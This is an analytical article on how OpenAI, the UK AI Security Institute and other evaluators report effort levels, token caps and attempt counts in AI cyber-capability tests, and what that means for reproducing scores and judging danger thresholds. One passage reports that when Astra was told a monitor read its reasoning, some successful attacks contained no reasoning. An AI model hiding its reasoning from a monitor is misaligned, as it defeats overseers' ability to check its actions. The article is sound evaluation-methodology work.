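OpenAI did state the effort level for some non-cyber tests in the 2025 cards. It ran o3 and o4-mini at high effort on PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce AI research. The GPT-5 card gives the same level for PaperBench and for SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs. OpenAI may have run its cyber tests at high effort too and seen no need to repeat this, or it may have mentioned high effort only where that differed from its usual setting.

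The GPT-5 card also has a general note about verbosity, a separate setting that controls how much visible text the model writes. OpenAI ran all its Preparedness tests at the highest verbosity it had trained the model for, above the `high` setting available to customers. It warns that changes in verbosity can affect scores. Changes in effort can also affect them, as GPT-5's results on CyberGym show.

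### Could a reader repeat o3's CTF score?

OpenAI reports that o3 solved 89 per cent of high-school-level challenges, 68 per cent of collegiate ones and 59 per cent of professional ones, given 12 attempts at each. The figures for o4-mini at the same three levels were 80, 55 and 41 per cent. The company used more than 100 public challenges, ran the agents on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and plotted only results without web browsing.

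A reader trying to reproduce OpenAI's scores could use the same operating system, switch off browsing and make the same number of attempts, but would have to guess which challenges OpenAI chose, how its scaffold worked, when it stopped a run and how much effort the models used. Trying all three o-series effort levels on 100 challenges, with 16 attempts each, would take 4,800 attempts instead of 1,600. Even a matching score wouldn't prove that OpenAI had used the same level, because a different scaffold or run cap could have offset a difference in effort.

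In its December 2024 o1 card, OpenAI (2024) was more specific about the run cap, which was 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. With 12 attempts at each challenge, o1 solved 46 per cent of the high-school challenges and 13 per cent of those at each of the two higher levels. OpenAI attributes the later improvement of o3 and o4-mini to better tool use and the ability to use long attempts. But without a stated run cap for o3, readers can't tell whether o3 made better use of the same 60 rounds or had more of them.

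OpenAI's scoring rule also makes it harder to judge how much the effort level could have affected the scores. The company made 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If *c* of the 16 attempts succeed, the usual formula is 1 − C(16 − *c*, 12)/C(16, 12), where C again counts combinations. One success gives 75 per cent, two give 95, and five or more give 100. However, OpenAI says it recorded the metric "over the best set of rollouts" (attempts). If that means it picked the best 12 attempts for each challenge, a single success would count as 100 per cent.

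Suppose higher effort raises a model's success rate on an easy challenge from 20 to 40 per cent of attempts. Its expected pass@12 rises only from 93 to 99.8 per cent. On a hard challenge, an increase in the success rate from 1 to 3 per cent raises expected pass@12 from 11 to 31 per cent. Pass@12 can therefore hide a large effect of effort on easy challenges and magnify a small one on hard challenges.

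### Run length in the GPT-5 card

For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI tested its full reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and a smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, on five cyber range scenarios. Without hints, the full model solved none of them. The mini model solved one, which requires the agent to gain extra privileges on a small network, in 2 of 30 attempts. OpenAI suggested that the smaller model did better because of run length.

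The difference between two successes and none could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.49), although the usual pass@12 formula converts them to scores of 65 per cent and zero. The mini model's results with hints are more convincing because, given a rough plan, it solved the same scenario consistently and became the first model to solve a harder one that imitates an online shop. OpenAI says the difference is probably due to how the two models construct solutions, and that the full model typically ran at a shorter length.

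If that explanation is right, a higher effort level might have made the full model work longer and solve more. In the cyber text, OpenAI doesn't state which level it used or whether it tried another, so readers can't tell whether the runs were shorter because of the model's limitations or because of the setting.

### Results at several effort levels

OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. In the card for the preview release, OpenAI says it shows a curve across effort levels instead of a single score, to give a fuller picture of what a model can do and how much effort it takes. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which accompanied the general release in July, OpenAI again says it shows how performance changes with reasoning effort.

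In its launch announcement, OpenAI reports that all three models improved strongly on ExploitGym with more reasoning. The pattern is clearer than in most of the independent cyber sweeps. ExploitGym also leaves more room for improvement than the altered CTF challenges that Honarvar and colleagues used, since even GPT-5.6 Sol's highest score was about 30 per cent.

OpenAI continued to compare settings in the GPT-6 card. The next table lists the scores in the card's text, and a dash means the text gives no score.

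| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | – | 43.4%, maximum effort | 81.7%, maximum effort | 100%, lowest effort tested |
| Newer version of ExploitBench | – | 0% | 5.5%, highest result | 31.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 79.1%, highest result | 34.2% | 66.3% | 85.4% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3%, highest result | 11.6% | 22.1% | – |
| SRE-Bench, four attempts | 68.7% | – | – | 99.2% |
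| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

ExploitBench has 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets full credit for a vulnerability if it takes control of the program in any of five attempts, and partial credit for reaching some of 16 intermediate goals. GPT-6 Sol's score of 81.7 per cent therefore includes partial credit and is not the share of vulnerabilities it fully exploited. For example, a model that took full control in 20 cases and reached half the goals in each of the other 21 would score 74 per cent.

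Astra scored 18 points more at its lowest tested effort than GPT-6 Sol did at its maximum, so the choice of model mattered more than the effort level on this benchmark. But the benchmark can't measure what higher effort adds once a model scores 100 per cent at the lowest level. OpenAI also warns that Astra may have memorised some of the vulnerabilities from its training data. In one case, Astra received the description and patch for one flaw, failed to exploit it, and then exploited a different published flaw that it recalled.

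OpenAI built the newer version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 31.5 per cent on this version, still far ahead of GPT-6 Sol but low enough that effort could make a large difference. The text gives no effort level for Astra's score, so readers can't tell how much of it depends on high effort.

### When the better model depends on the budget

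On ExploitGym, the ranking of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol depends on how many tokens they use. In each of the benchmark's 869 challenges, a model has to turn a known bug into a working attack and retrieve a flag. OpenAI reports that the newer model, GPT-6 Sol, succeeds more often when both produce a similar number of output tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol reaches a higher maximum success rate, 30.3 per cent against 22.1 per cent for GPT-6 Sol, by using substantially more tokens.

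If each model tried every challenge once, that eight-point lead is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-6 Sol would look worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in a report that gave only each model's highest score, but better in one that compared them at equal output. GPT-5.6 Sol also has the higher maximum score on SEC-bench Pro, although the two models perform about equally there when they produce similar amounts of output.

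A graph of success against tokens doesn't always come from an effort sweep. OpenAI can make one from a single set of runs at a fixed effort level by recording how many tokens the agent had used when it found each solution. An attack that succeeds after 300,000 tokens counts as a success at a limit of 300,000 but as a failure at 200,000. An effort sweep needs separate runs at each level. At higher levels, an agent may use more of its first 200,000 tokens on reasoning and fewer on commands, so the two methods can give different curves.

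OpenAI says only that it reports ExploitGym results "as a function of output tokens", which could describe either method. It also says that Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol is greatest "at lower solution lengths", which fits sorting runs by length slightly better. A graph of runs sorted by length would show how much a longer run helps, but not the effect of raising the setting from `medium` to `high`.

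The number of attempts is also uncertain on some tests. SEC-bench Pro has 183 vulnerabilities in the version that OpenAI used, but none of the four scores in the table equals a whole number of solves out of 183, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts or scored a different number of tasks. For the GPT-6 card, it also changed the benchmark's public grading method because it found that the method couldn't trace a bug's cause accurately enough. A reader who repeats the test with the public method could therefore get a different score even at the same effort level.

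### Repeating the attack on a browser

OpenAI describes its settings most fully for the tests that bear most directly on the Critical threshold. In these tests, Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. The model worked in the standard version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at Ultra effort, with web access and up to 64 subagents. It received the source code, working copies of the software and common research tools. Human experts supervised the runs for safety but weren't allowed to give the model ideas.

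Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

This is much more than OpenAI disclosed about o3. A reader with access to Astra could use the same agent, effort level, tools and maximum number of subagents. They would still have to choose the browser and its version, because OpenAI withheld the names of the targets. They would also have to guess how many tokens the attacks used and whether OpenAI made other attempts that failed. "Ultra" also needs an explanation, because OpenAI's guide to reasoning models doesn't list it among the effort levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Sol. When an agent can call on 64 others, the effort level of each one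 doesn't determine the total amount of work they do.

Safeguards make some cyber results harder for outsiders to repeat, even when they know the settings. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors look for suspicious activity by users of GPT-5.3-Codex and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. An outside tester could select the right model and effort level and still get some answers from GPT-5.2. Refusals could also lower the score. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Sol and Luna with fewer cyber refusals only to approved users who do authorised defensive work.

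An older model's scores in a new card may also differ from those in earlier cards. OpenAI says that when it compares a new model with an older one, it may use a later version of the older model than it originally tested. To compare scores across cards, a reader would therefore need to know the exact version as well as the effort level.

### Effort settings and safety thresholds

The effort level matters most when a company concludes that a model is below a danger threshold, because a model that falls short at a low setting might still cross the threshold at a higher one. A model that crosses it at a low setting has already shown the ability. A developer that wants to show a model is safe therefore has more reason to test the strongest setting, and to say that it did, than one that announces a dangerous ability.

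OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is Critical doesn't depend much on the effort levels missing from some of its benchmark results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach that level, and the attacks on the browser and operating system are direct evidence for it. The conclusions about o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 depend more on the missing effort levels, because OpenAI placed all three models below High. In both 2025 cards, the company says it compared the pass@12 score on CTF challenges with the thresholds in its framework, but the text gives neither the effort level nor the score that would have counted as High.

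Because OpenAI concluded that o3 and o4-mini were below High, it didn't have to produce a Safeguards Report, an internal document explaining how it will limit the risk. Under an earlier version of the framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk rating after safeguards was Medium or lower, and it rated o3-mini Low for cybersecurity.

A higher effort level alone probably wouldn't have changed the rating of o3 or GPT-5. o3 couldn't solve either cyber range unless OpenAI gave it part of the solution as code, and the full GPT-5 model solved none of the five scenarios unaided. OpenAI judged that even the mini model, which worked longer and did better, was well short of High. But the effort level could change the rating of a model close to a threshold. GPT-5's solve rate on CyberGym almost tripled between `minimal` and `high`, so a developer whose threshold lay between the two scores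 could place the same model above or below it, depending on the setting.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 2026). Now that models are at or above High, the next important level to rule out is Critical. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Sol and Luna were below Critical after running automated cyber tests on both, and it stated that the ExploitBench scores came from maximum effort. Those scores are better evidence for the conclusion than scores at an unknown setting would be. Both models also scored far below Astra on the newer version of ExploitBench.

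### Possible reasons for leaving the setting out

In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound, and safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest setting it deploys. Testing capabilities at maximum effort makes sense, and a developer that always does so could argue that it doesn't need to name the setting each time. OpenAI's general statement is useful, but it doesn't show which effort levels the company used for models it had tested a year earlier.

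The GPT-5 card gives reason to doubt that the cyber tests used the strongest configuration. OpenAI also offered gpt-5-thinking-pro, which runs the full model with extra parallel computation. The company tested this version on biological risks because parallel computation can raise scores and the model was close to the High threshold in biology. The card's discussion of cyber tests includes no results for it. This omission may have been reasonable because GPT-5 was further from the threshold in cybersecurity, but customers could still buy a stronger configuration than those whose cyber results OpenAI described.

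In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi argues that OpenAI largely tested something other than the o1 model it released, and that the scores were too low to be a credible measure of what o1 could do. OpenAI found that o1 did about as well as or worse than the earlier o1-preview on CTF challenges, solving 13 per cent of the collegiate ones compared with o1-preview's 25 per cent. If thezvi is right, readers needed to know which version of the model OpenAI had tested as well as the effort level.

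Maximum effort isn't guaranteed to give the highest score. When a run has a token cap, extra reasoning can use up tokens that the agent needs for its next command. A high effort setting also doesn't guarantee much written reasoning, at least under unusual conditions. In a test of whether software could detect misbehaviour from Astra's reasoning, OpenAI told the model that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Some of the successful attacks at the highest effort levels then contained no reasoning tokens. Results at several effort levels are therefore more informative than assuming that the highest level scores best.

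Developers may also withhold details for security reasons. OpenAI withholds the names of the software in the browser and operating-system tests, and how the attacks work, because other people's systems may still be vulnerable. It does the same for most of Sandbox Bench. These precautions are sensible, but they don't apply to the effort level, which is of little use to an attacker trying to exploit a particular flaw. OpenAI published the Ultra setting and the number of subagents for the same tests in which it withheld the names of the targets.

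The best defence for not stating the reasoning setting is that other settings can matter more. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI attributed GPT-5.2-Codex's strong CTF results to compaction, which condenses earlier work so that a model can continue through a long session. The number of attempts can also change a result. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent solved the privilege scenario in none of 16 attempts for its own system card, but in one of 30 for the GPT-5 system card. A system that succeeds once in 30 attempts on average would fail 16 times in a row about 58 per cent of the time, so the agent's ability may not have changed.

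But this is a reason to report those settings as well as effort, and the 2025 cards leave out the run cap too. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* repeats OpenAI's figures for CTF success, which rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November. Better models, longer runs, compaction and higher effort could all have contributed to the rise. Readers can only begin to separate these causes if OpenAI states each setting for both results, including the effort level, which usually takes one word to state.

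## Whether independent evaluators and benchmark authors state the setting

Independent evaluators usually state a run cap for their cyber tests but seldom state an effort level. The UK's AI Security Institute states its caps carefully but gives no effort level for its cyber scores. Irregular, a company that tests leading models on security tasks, stated both a cap and an effort level for one model but neither for a later one.

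AISI describes its cyber tests in three posts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a single model, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* covers the effect of larger caps, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers the trend over time. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) reused some of AISI's cyber results in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study of seven benchmarks.

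Irregular, a private evaluator, published *Model Evaluation*, on GPT-5.3-Codex, and *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Lyptus Research, also a private evaluator, published a study summarised in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The table also includes three benchmarks. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) had agents find, exploit and patch flaws for which organisations had paid rewards. Princeton University's *Cybench* leaderboard ranks models on 40 professional-level CTF challenges. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) ranks models on finding and patching bugs in open-source software.

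| Evaluator and test | Date | Run cap | Effort level | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 2.5, 50 or 100 million tokens, by test | Not stated | 5 to 15, by test and model |
| AISI and Irregular, larger caps | By April 2026 | 50 million tokens (AISI); 1,000 turns (Irregular) | Not stated | Not stated |
| AISI, time horizons | By May 2026 | 2.5 million tokens | Not stated | Not stated |
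| McFadyen and colleagues, reused cyber data | June 2026 | 50 or 100 million tokens | Not stated with the cyber data | 5 |
| McFadyen and colleagues, other subjects | June 2026 | 5 to 30 million tokens | `xhigh` (Anthropic), `high` (OpenAI) | 5 per feedback condition |
| Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex | Undated | 1,000 tool calls | `xhigh` | Not stated |
| Irregular, GPT-5.4-Thinking | Undated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
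| Lyptus, as reported by The Decoder | 2026 | 2 or 10 million tokens | Not in the news report | Not in the news report |
| Zhang and colleagues, BountyBench | 2025 | 50 model calls for the custom agents | `high` for o3; no label for o4-mini | Up to 3 |
| Princeton's *Cybench* leaderboard | July 2025 | Not shown | Medium for o3-mini; no label for the others | 1 or 2 |
| Vals AI, CyberBench | 5 November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

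### The UK institute's token caps

AISI tracks progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, where length is how long a human expert would need. AISI estimates these lengths for a suite of self-contained hacking problems, using timed attempts for over a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

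These horizons assume a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the cap low to make results comparable over time, and says that this understates what models can do. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and always solved the sixth once the cap was removed, so its failures on that task were due to the cap.

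AISI and Irregular each reran a subset of their private tasks to see how much larger caps would add. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the cap added about the same number of percentage points. The runs were affordable, averaging about $10 each and always costing less than $60, but a full evaluation needs many of them.

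AISI gives the example of a model that might score 5 per cent at 2 million tokens and 30 per cent at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the token cap, so each doubling would add about 5.4 points on average. By that estimate, if a higher effort setting doubled the tokens an agent used per turn without improving its decisions, the model would lose about five points, because the effect would be like halving the cap. Higher effort would raise the score only if better decisions added more points than that.

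McFadyen and colleagues checked whether scores were still rising when attempts reached the cap. They measured the slope of the curve over the last doubling of tokens:

*g* = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here *y* is the success rate in per cent, and *g* is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counted as still growing if *g* was at least 1. On AISI's 71 CTF challenges, the curves for all ten models were still growing at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the curves for three of five models were still growing at 100 million tokens.

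The standard is easy to meet, because a slope of 1 corresponds to a gain of only 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling, from 25 to 50 million tokens. Each model makes 355 attempts, five at each of 71 challenges, and two successes in that range are enough to give a slope of 1.9. The finding supports the claim that the cap still mattered a little for every model, but it doesn't show by how much.

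AISI concludes that the measured rate of progress also depends partly on the token cap the tester chooses. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that one leading model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. It also reports that horizons doubled every 67 to 91 days at the lower cap and every 40 to 50 days at the higher one.

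It could depend on the effort level for the same reason. A fixed token cap holds one condition constant as new models arrive, but leaving the effort level unset doesn't, because GPT-5 reasons by default and GPT-5.1 doesn't. AISI may well have chosen its effort levels deliberately, but it doesn't state them in its posts.

AISI's reporting is otherwise very good. Its post on Claude Mythos Preview gives the cap and the number of runs for each chart, and marks the point on the curve where some models have fewer runs. The post also reports versions of the same model separately. The first version AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. That difference alone could be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37), but the later version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier version couldn't complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's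 *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

AISI has also asked other evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, but not their effort settings. A survey by McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including system cards, benchmark papers and leaderboards, for six details of the set-up. The token cap was missing from 42 sources, the number of attempts from 34, and the turn cap and cost cap from 57 each. Some of these gaps are harmless, since a test with a strict time limit may not need a turn cap. The survey didn't check for the effort level, so the number of sources that left it out is unknown.

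### Why a stated cap doesn't reveal the effort level

Lyptus used 291 tasks and tests with ten security professionals to estimate the length of task that models complete half the time. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the estimate was 3.1 hours with a cap of 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with a cap of 10 million. The Decoder gives both caps but not the effort level, which readers can't work out from the caps.

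The table shows why by applying Lyptus's two caps to the hypothetical agent from earlier, which uses 500 reasoning tokens per turn at a low setting and 4,000 at a high one. The table also counts the tokens the agent rereads.

| Cap and setting | Turns | Total tokens | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million, low | 50 | 1.94 million | 25,000 |
| 2 million, high | 48 | 1.96 million | 192,000 |
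| 10 million, low | 114 | 9.89 million | 57,000 |
| 10 million, high | 112 | 9.94 million | 448,000 |

At either cap, the agent does nearly eight times as much reasoning at the high setting, but the number of turns and the total tokens barely change. So readers may not be able to tell the effort level even if an evaluator publishes the tokens used in every run. They could learn much more about it from a separate count of reasoning tokens.

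The example also shows that raising the turn cap can't replace raising the effort setting, because a larger cap lets the agent try more commands, while a higher effort setting lets it think longer about each one. An agent that runs out of turns needs the larger cap, but one that keeps misreading the same program may need the higher effort setting.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran security agents in Inspect with a cost limit and calculated the success rate at every smaller budget from the same runs. The agents had no information about their cost or token budgets, which makes the calculation more reliable, since an agent with that information might have worked differently as its budget ran low. This method shows the effect of a cap without additional runs, but comparing effort levels still requires separate ones.

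AISI's experiments didn't test a range of effort settings either. AISI and Irregular varied the length of the runs, and McFadyen and colleagues kept effort high throughout the part of their study where they state the setting.

### Labels on benchmarks and leaderboards

In July 2025, Princeton's Cybench leaderboard had an effort label for only one of its nine entries, o3-mini, which was marked "med." The entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't show whether thinking was on. o3-mini ranked first, solving 10 of the 40 challenges (25 per cent), while o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved eight (20 per cent). With a difference of two challenges and only one run for each of these three models, their order means little.

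The leaderboard reports the cost of each run. o1-preview cost $117.89 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $12.90 for the same score. The $5.88 figure for o3-mini is based on an assumed price because the real one wasn't yet available. But cost depends on both the model's price per token and the number of tokens it used, so readers can't infer the effort level from it any better than from the token cap.

Zhang and colleagues include the effort level in the name of one model, "o3-high", but not in the name of o4-mini. Both ran in Codex CLI. With up to three attempts per task, o3 exploited 47.5 per cent of the 40 vulnerabilities and o4-mini 32.5 per cent. If o4-mini ran at its default, `medium`, the gap reflects differences in both effort and model. The gap is six vulnerabilities, which is only about 1.4 standard errors.

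BountyBench also shows why reporting the effort level isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues ran o3 at `high` in their own scaffold too, with a limit of 8,192 output tokens per response, about a third of the minimum that OpenAI recommends. They published the limit, so readers can see that it could have cut off some of o3's longer responses and that "o3-high" may have had less room to reason in this scaffold than the label implies.

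Some benchmarks let the tester set the run cap. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has 920 tasks in which an agent must find a vulnerability, write an input that triggers it and then patch the code. An agent that fails at any step can retry until it reaches a cost or time budget, which the tester can configure. Two teams could follow the benchmark's rules and still give their agents very different chances of success. Readers need both the budget and the effort level to interpret a CyberGym-E2E score.

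Vals AI publishes more about resource use than most leaderboards. It names its scaffold, mini-swe-agent, and lists the average cost, tokens and time per test for 48 entries, but it does not state an effort level or run cap. GPT-6 Sol scored 77.98 per cent with 3.5 million tokens per test, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 75.48 per cent with 19.5 million. Claude Haiku 5.5 may have run at a higher effort level, or it may have taken more turns.

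The missing effort levels matter because the first and tenth entries are 6.7 points apart, so a modest effect of effort could reorder most of the top ten. Chance could do the same. The benchmark has 60 tasks in which the agent must write an input that crashes a program and 56 in which it must patch one. With one attempt at each, the standard error of the difference between two strong models is about five points.

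Refusals have a larger effect than either. Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure. It lists Claude Opus 5.5 twice, at 74.58 per cent with the label "CVP" and 55.36 per cent without it. CVP presumably stands for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved users access to more of a model's cyber abilities.

The overall scores are consistent with a simple average of the crash and patch tracks, so we can estimate how much each track contributes to the gap. The most likely split is 37 crashes and 49 patches with the label, and 15 crashes and 48 patches without it. If that split is right, Claude Opus 5.5 patched almost equally well in both cases, and nearly all of the difference came from the crash tasks, which look like attacks.

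GPT-6 Astra ranks 45th, with 41.07 per cent, despite its Critical rating. Its score is consistent with 46 patches and no crashes, though other splits are possible. Refusals are a much better explanation for a low score from this model than a lack of skill. Higher effort probably wouldn't help a model that refuses the task, so an effort level would be of little use to readers without the number of refusals. Vals AI publishes refusal counts.

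### The most complete reports

Among reports on cyber tests, Irregular's report on GPT-5.3-Codex comes closest to a full description of the setup. It gives the scaffold (Codex CLI), the effort level (`xhigh`), the cap (1,000 tool calls) and one important tool (web search). The model scored 86 per cent on network security tasks, 72 per cent on vulnerability research and exploitation, and 53 per cent on avoiding detection. It completed none of the longer attack scenarios. Because the report states the settings, readers can rule out a low effort level as the cause of those failures, and the cap of 1,000 calls probably isn't the cause either.

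The report is less helpful for comparing models. Irregular found GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, but it ran the new model in Codex CLI and the two older ones in its own scaffold, and it gives no effort level for the older ones. If Codex CLI suited these tasks less well than Irregular's scaffold, the comparison could have hidden a real improvement in the model. The report also omits the number of attempts, so readers can't judge how precise the percentages are.

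Irregular's report on GPT-5.4-Thinking describes a clear improvement over GPT-5.2-Thinking on the longer scenarios, some of which the newer model completed. The report doesn't give scores or state the scaffold, cap or effort level. The improvement may come entirely from the model, but readers can't rule out that the agent had a better scaffold or more turns.

McFadyen and colleagues give the fullest account, but it covers coding, maths, medicine and general knowledge rather than hacking. They state the effort level, a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens per response and a total token cap, and specify that the cap includes input, output and reasoning tokens. They also explain when the scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary, how many answers an agent could submit and whether the agent was told when an answer was wrong.

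They also report why attempts ended. On Terminal-Bench, when agents got no feedback on their answers, 34.5 per cent of attempts used up all their tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 7.9 per cent did, and the rest stopped because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. A higher token cap could therefore have helped in many Terminal-Bench attempts but in few SWE-Bench Pro attempts.

Even this account is unclear about which setting applied to each model. Claude Opus 4 accepts only a thinking budget and OpenAI's models accept only an effort level, so the two settings can't both have applied to every model as stated. Claude Opus 4 probably ran with the 16,000-token budget. McFadyen and colleagues chose that number because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, reportedly peaks there, but the best budget for a hacking agent could be different.

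The cyber results in the same study come from AISI's earlier runs. McFadyen and colleagues describe the caps, the five attempts per task and the feedback that agents received, but not the effort level. They left the cyber results out of their analysis of feedback and repeated answers because the runs hadn't followed the study's controlled design.

### A comparison that mixes sources

Missing settings matter most when someone collects scores from several sources. Li, W and colleagues (2026), in *Feyospace-v1*, trained three open models for security work and tested them on CyberGym. Feyospace-s1, one of the three, scored 63.24 per cent and ranked tenth on the official leaderboard on 1 September 2026. The paper lists the models' results beside 85.6 per cent for GPT-5.5 Cyber and 83.1 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview.

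Chance can't explain why Feyospace-s1 is so far behind. If each model tried all 1,507 tasks once, even the smaller gap, 19.9 points, is more than 12 standard errors. Differences in how the tests were run could account for part of the gap. On the same benchmark, GPT-5 scored 14.3 points higher at `high` effort than at `minimal`, and Ding and Wu's stricter check of GLM-5.3's successes lowered its score by 6.5 points.

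Together, these two effects are about as large as the gap. They could explain all of it only if both disadvantaged Feyospace-s1 by nearly the maximum amount, which is unlikely. The two commercial models are therefore probably better at the task, though how much better is uncertain.

The number of attempts could matter even more. If a model had the same 63.24 per cent chance of solving every task, and one success in two attempts counted as a solve, it would score 86.5 per cent, higher than both commercial models. The real gain would be smaller, because a model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Still, single-attempt scores shouldn't be compared directly with scores that take the best of several attempts.

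The order of the two commercial models is much less certain. Their scores are 2.5 points apart, about 1.9 standard errors, and a small difference in effort, run cap or scoring could reverse the order. To rank them, a reader would have to trace each score to its original run and check the effort level, the cap, the scaffold and the number of attempts. Rerunning both models under the same conditions would be better, but few outsiders could do it because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their most advanced cyber capabilities.

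## Repeating a cyber result and comparing models fairly

Someone repeating a published cyber test can use the same model name, challenges and software and still run the model at a different effort level. This is most likely when the original tester left the effort setting blank, because the provider can later change the default.

### How a setting changes under the same model name

In spring 2026, Anthropic changed the default effort level in Claude Code, its coding agent, twice in five weeks. The company's post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Claude sometimes thought for so long at `high` that the tool appeared frozen. In its tests, Anthropic found that `medium` gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits, so it made `medium` the default on 4 March. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.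 By late April, the default was `xhigh` for Claude Opus 4.7 and `high` for all other models.

A tester who ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code without choosing a level would therefore have got `high` on 3 March, `medium` on 5 March and `high` again on 8 April. The change didn't affect the API, the interface through which other software calls the model. Claude Code sends its own effort value with each request, so two people testing the same model on the same day in March could have got different levels if one used Claude Code and the other called the API directly.

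Two other changes to Claude Code overlapped with this one or followed soon after.

| Dates in 2026 | What changed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default effort was `medium` instead of `high` | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug discarded older reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

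The bug could have affected a CTF agent that waited more than an hour for a password-cracking program to finish. From then on, the agent would still have seen its earlier commands but not most of the reasoning behind them. The length limits had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation. Anthropic's tests didn't initially reproduce the problems users reported, and the company took more than a week to find the cause of the bug. An outside tester whose score fell in early April would have had little chance of working out why.

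Fortune (2026) reported in April that Pro subscribers to Claude's desktop app or to Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, couldn't change the default effort level, so they couldn't restore the old setting.

A blank setting can also mean different things for different models from the same company. For *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) checked the documentation for seven models in July 2026 and sent test requests to each. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both default to `high` effort, but according to the documentation, a blank thinking setting means adaptive thinking on Sonnet 5 and no thinking on Opus 4.8. If a tester replaced Sonnet 5 with Opus 4.8 in a scaffold that left effort and thinking blank, the effort level would stay the same but the separate thinking phase would disappear.

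Providers sometimes withdraw a control. Claude Fable 5 returned an error when Moon tried to turn thinking off, so nobody can use that model to repeat CyberGym's comparison of thinking on and off. An error at least alerts the tester. It is more dangerous when a scaffold silently drops the setting, as Docker's tool does for xAI and Mistral models, because the run finishes normally and produces a plausible score.

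Stating the default setting explicitly in the request is a sensible precaution, though it may not reproduce an earlier run exactly. Moon gave Claude Sonnet 5 30 maths problems, five times each with `high` written in the request and five times with the field blank, which should have been equivalent. Accuracy was almost the same, at 92.7 and 91.3 per cent, but the calls with `high` written out cost about 15 per cent more on average, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero. Those calls always came first in the queue, so a short-term change in the service could explain the difference in cost.

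### Temperature, top-p and the output limit

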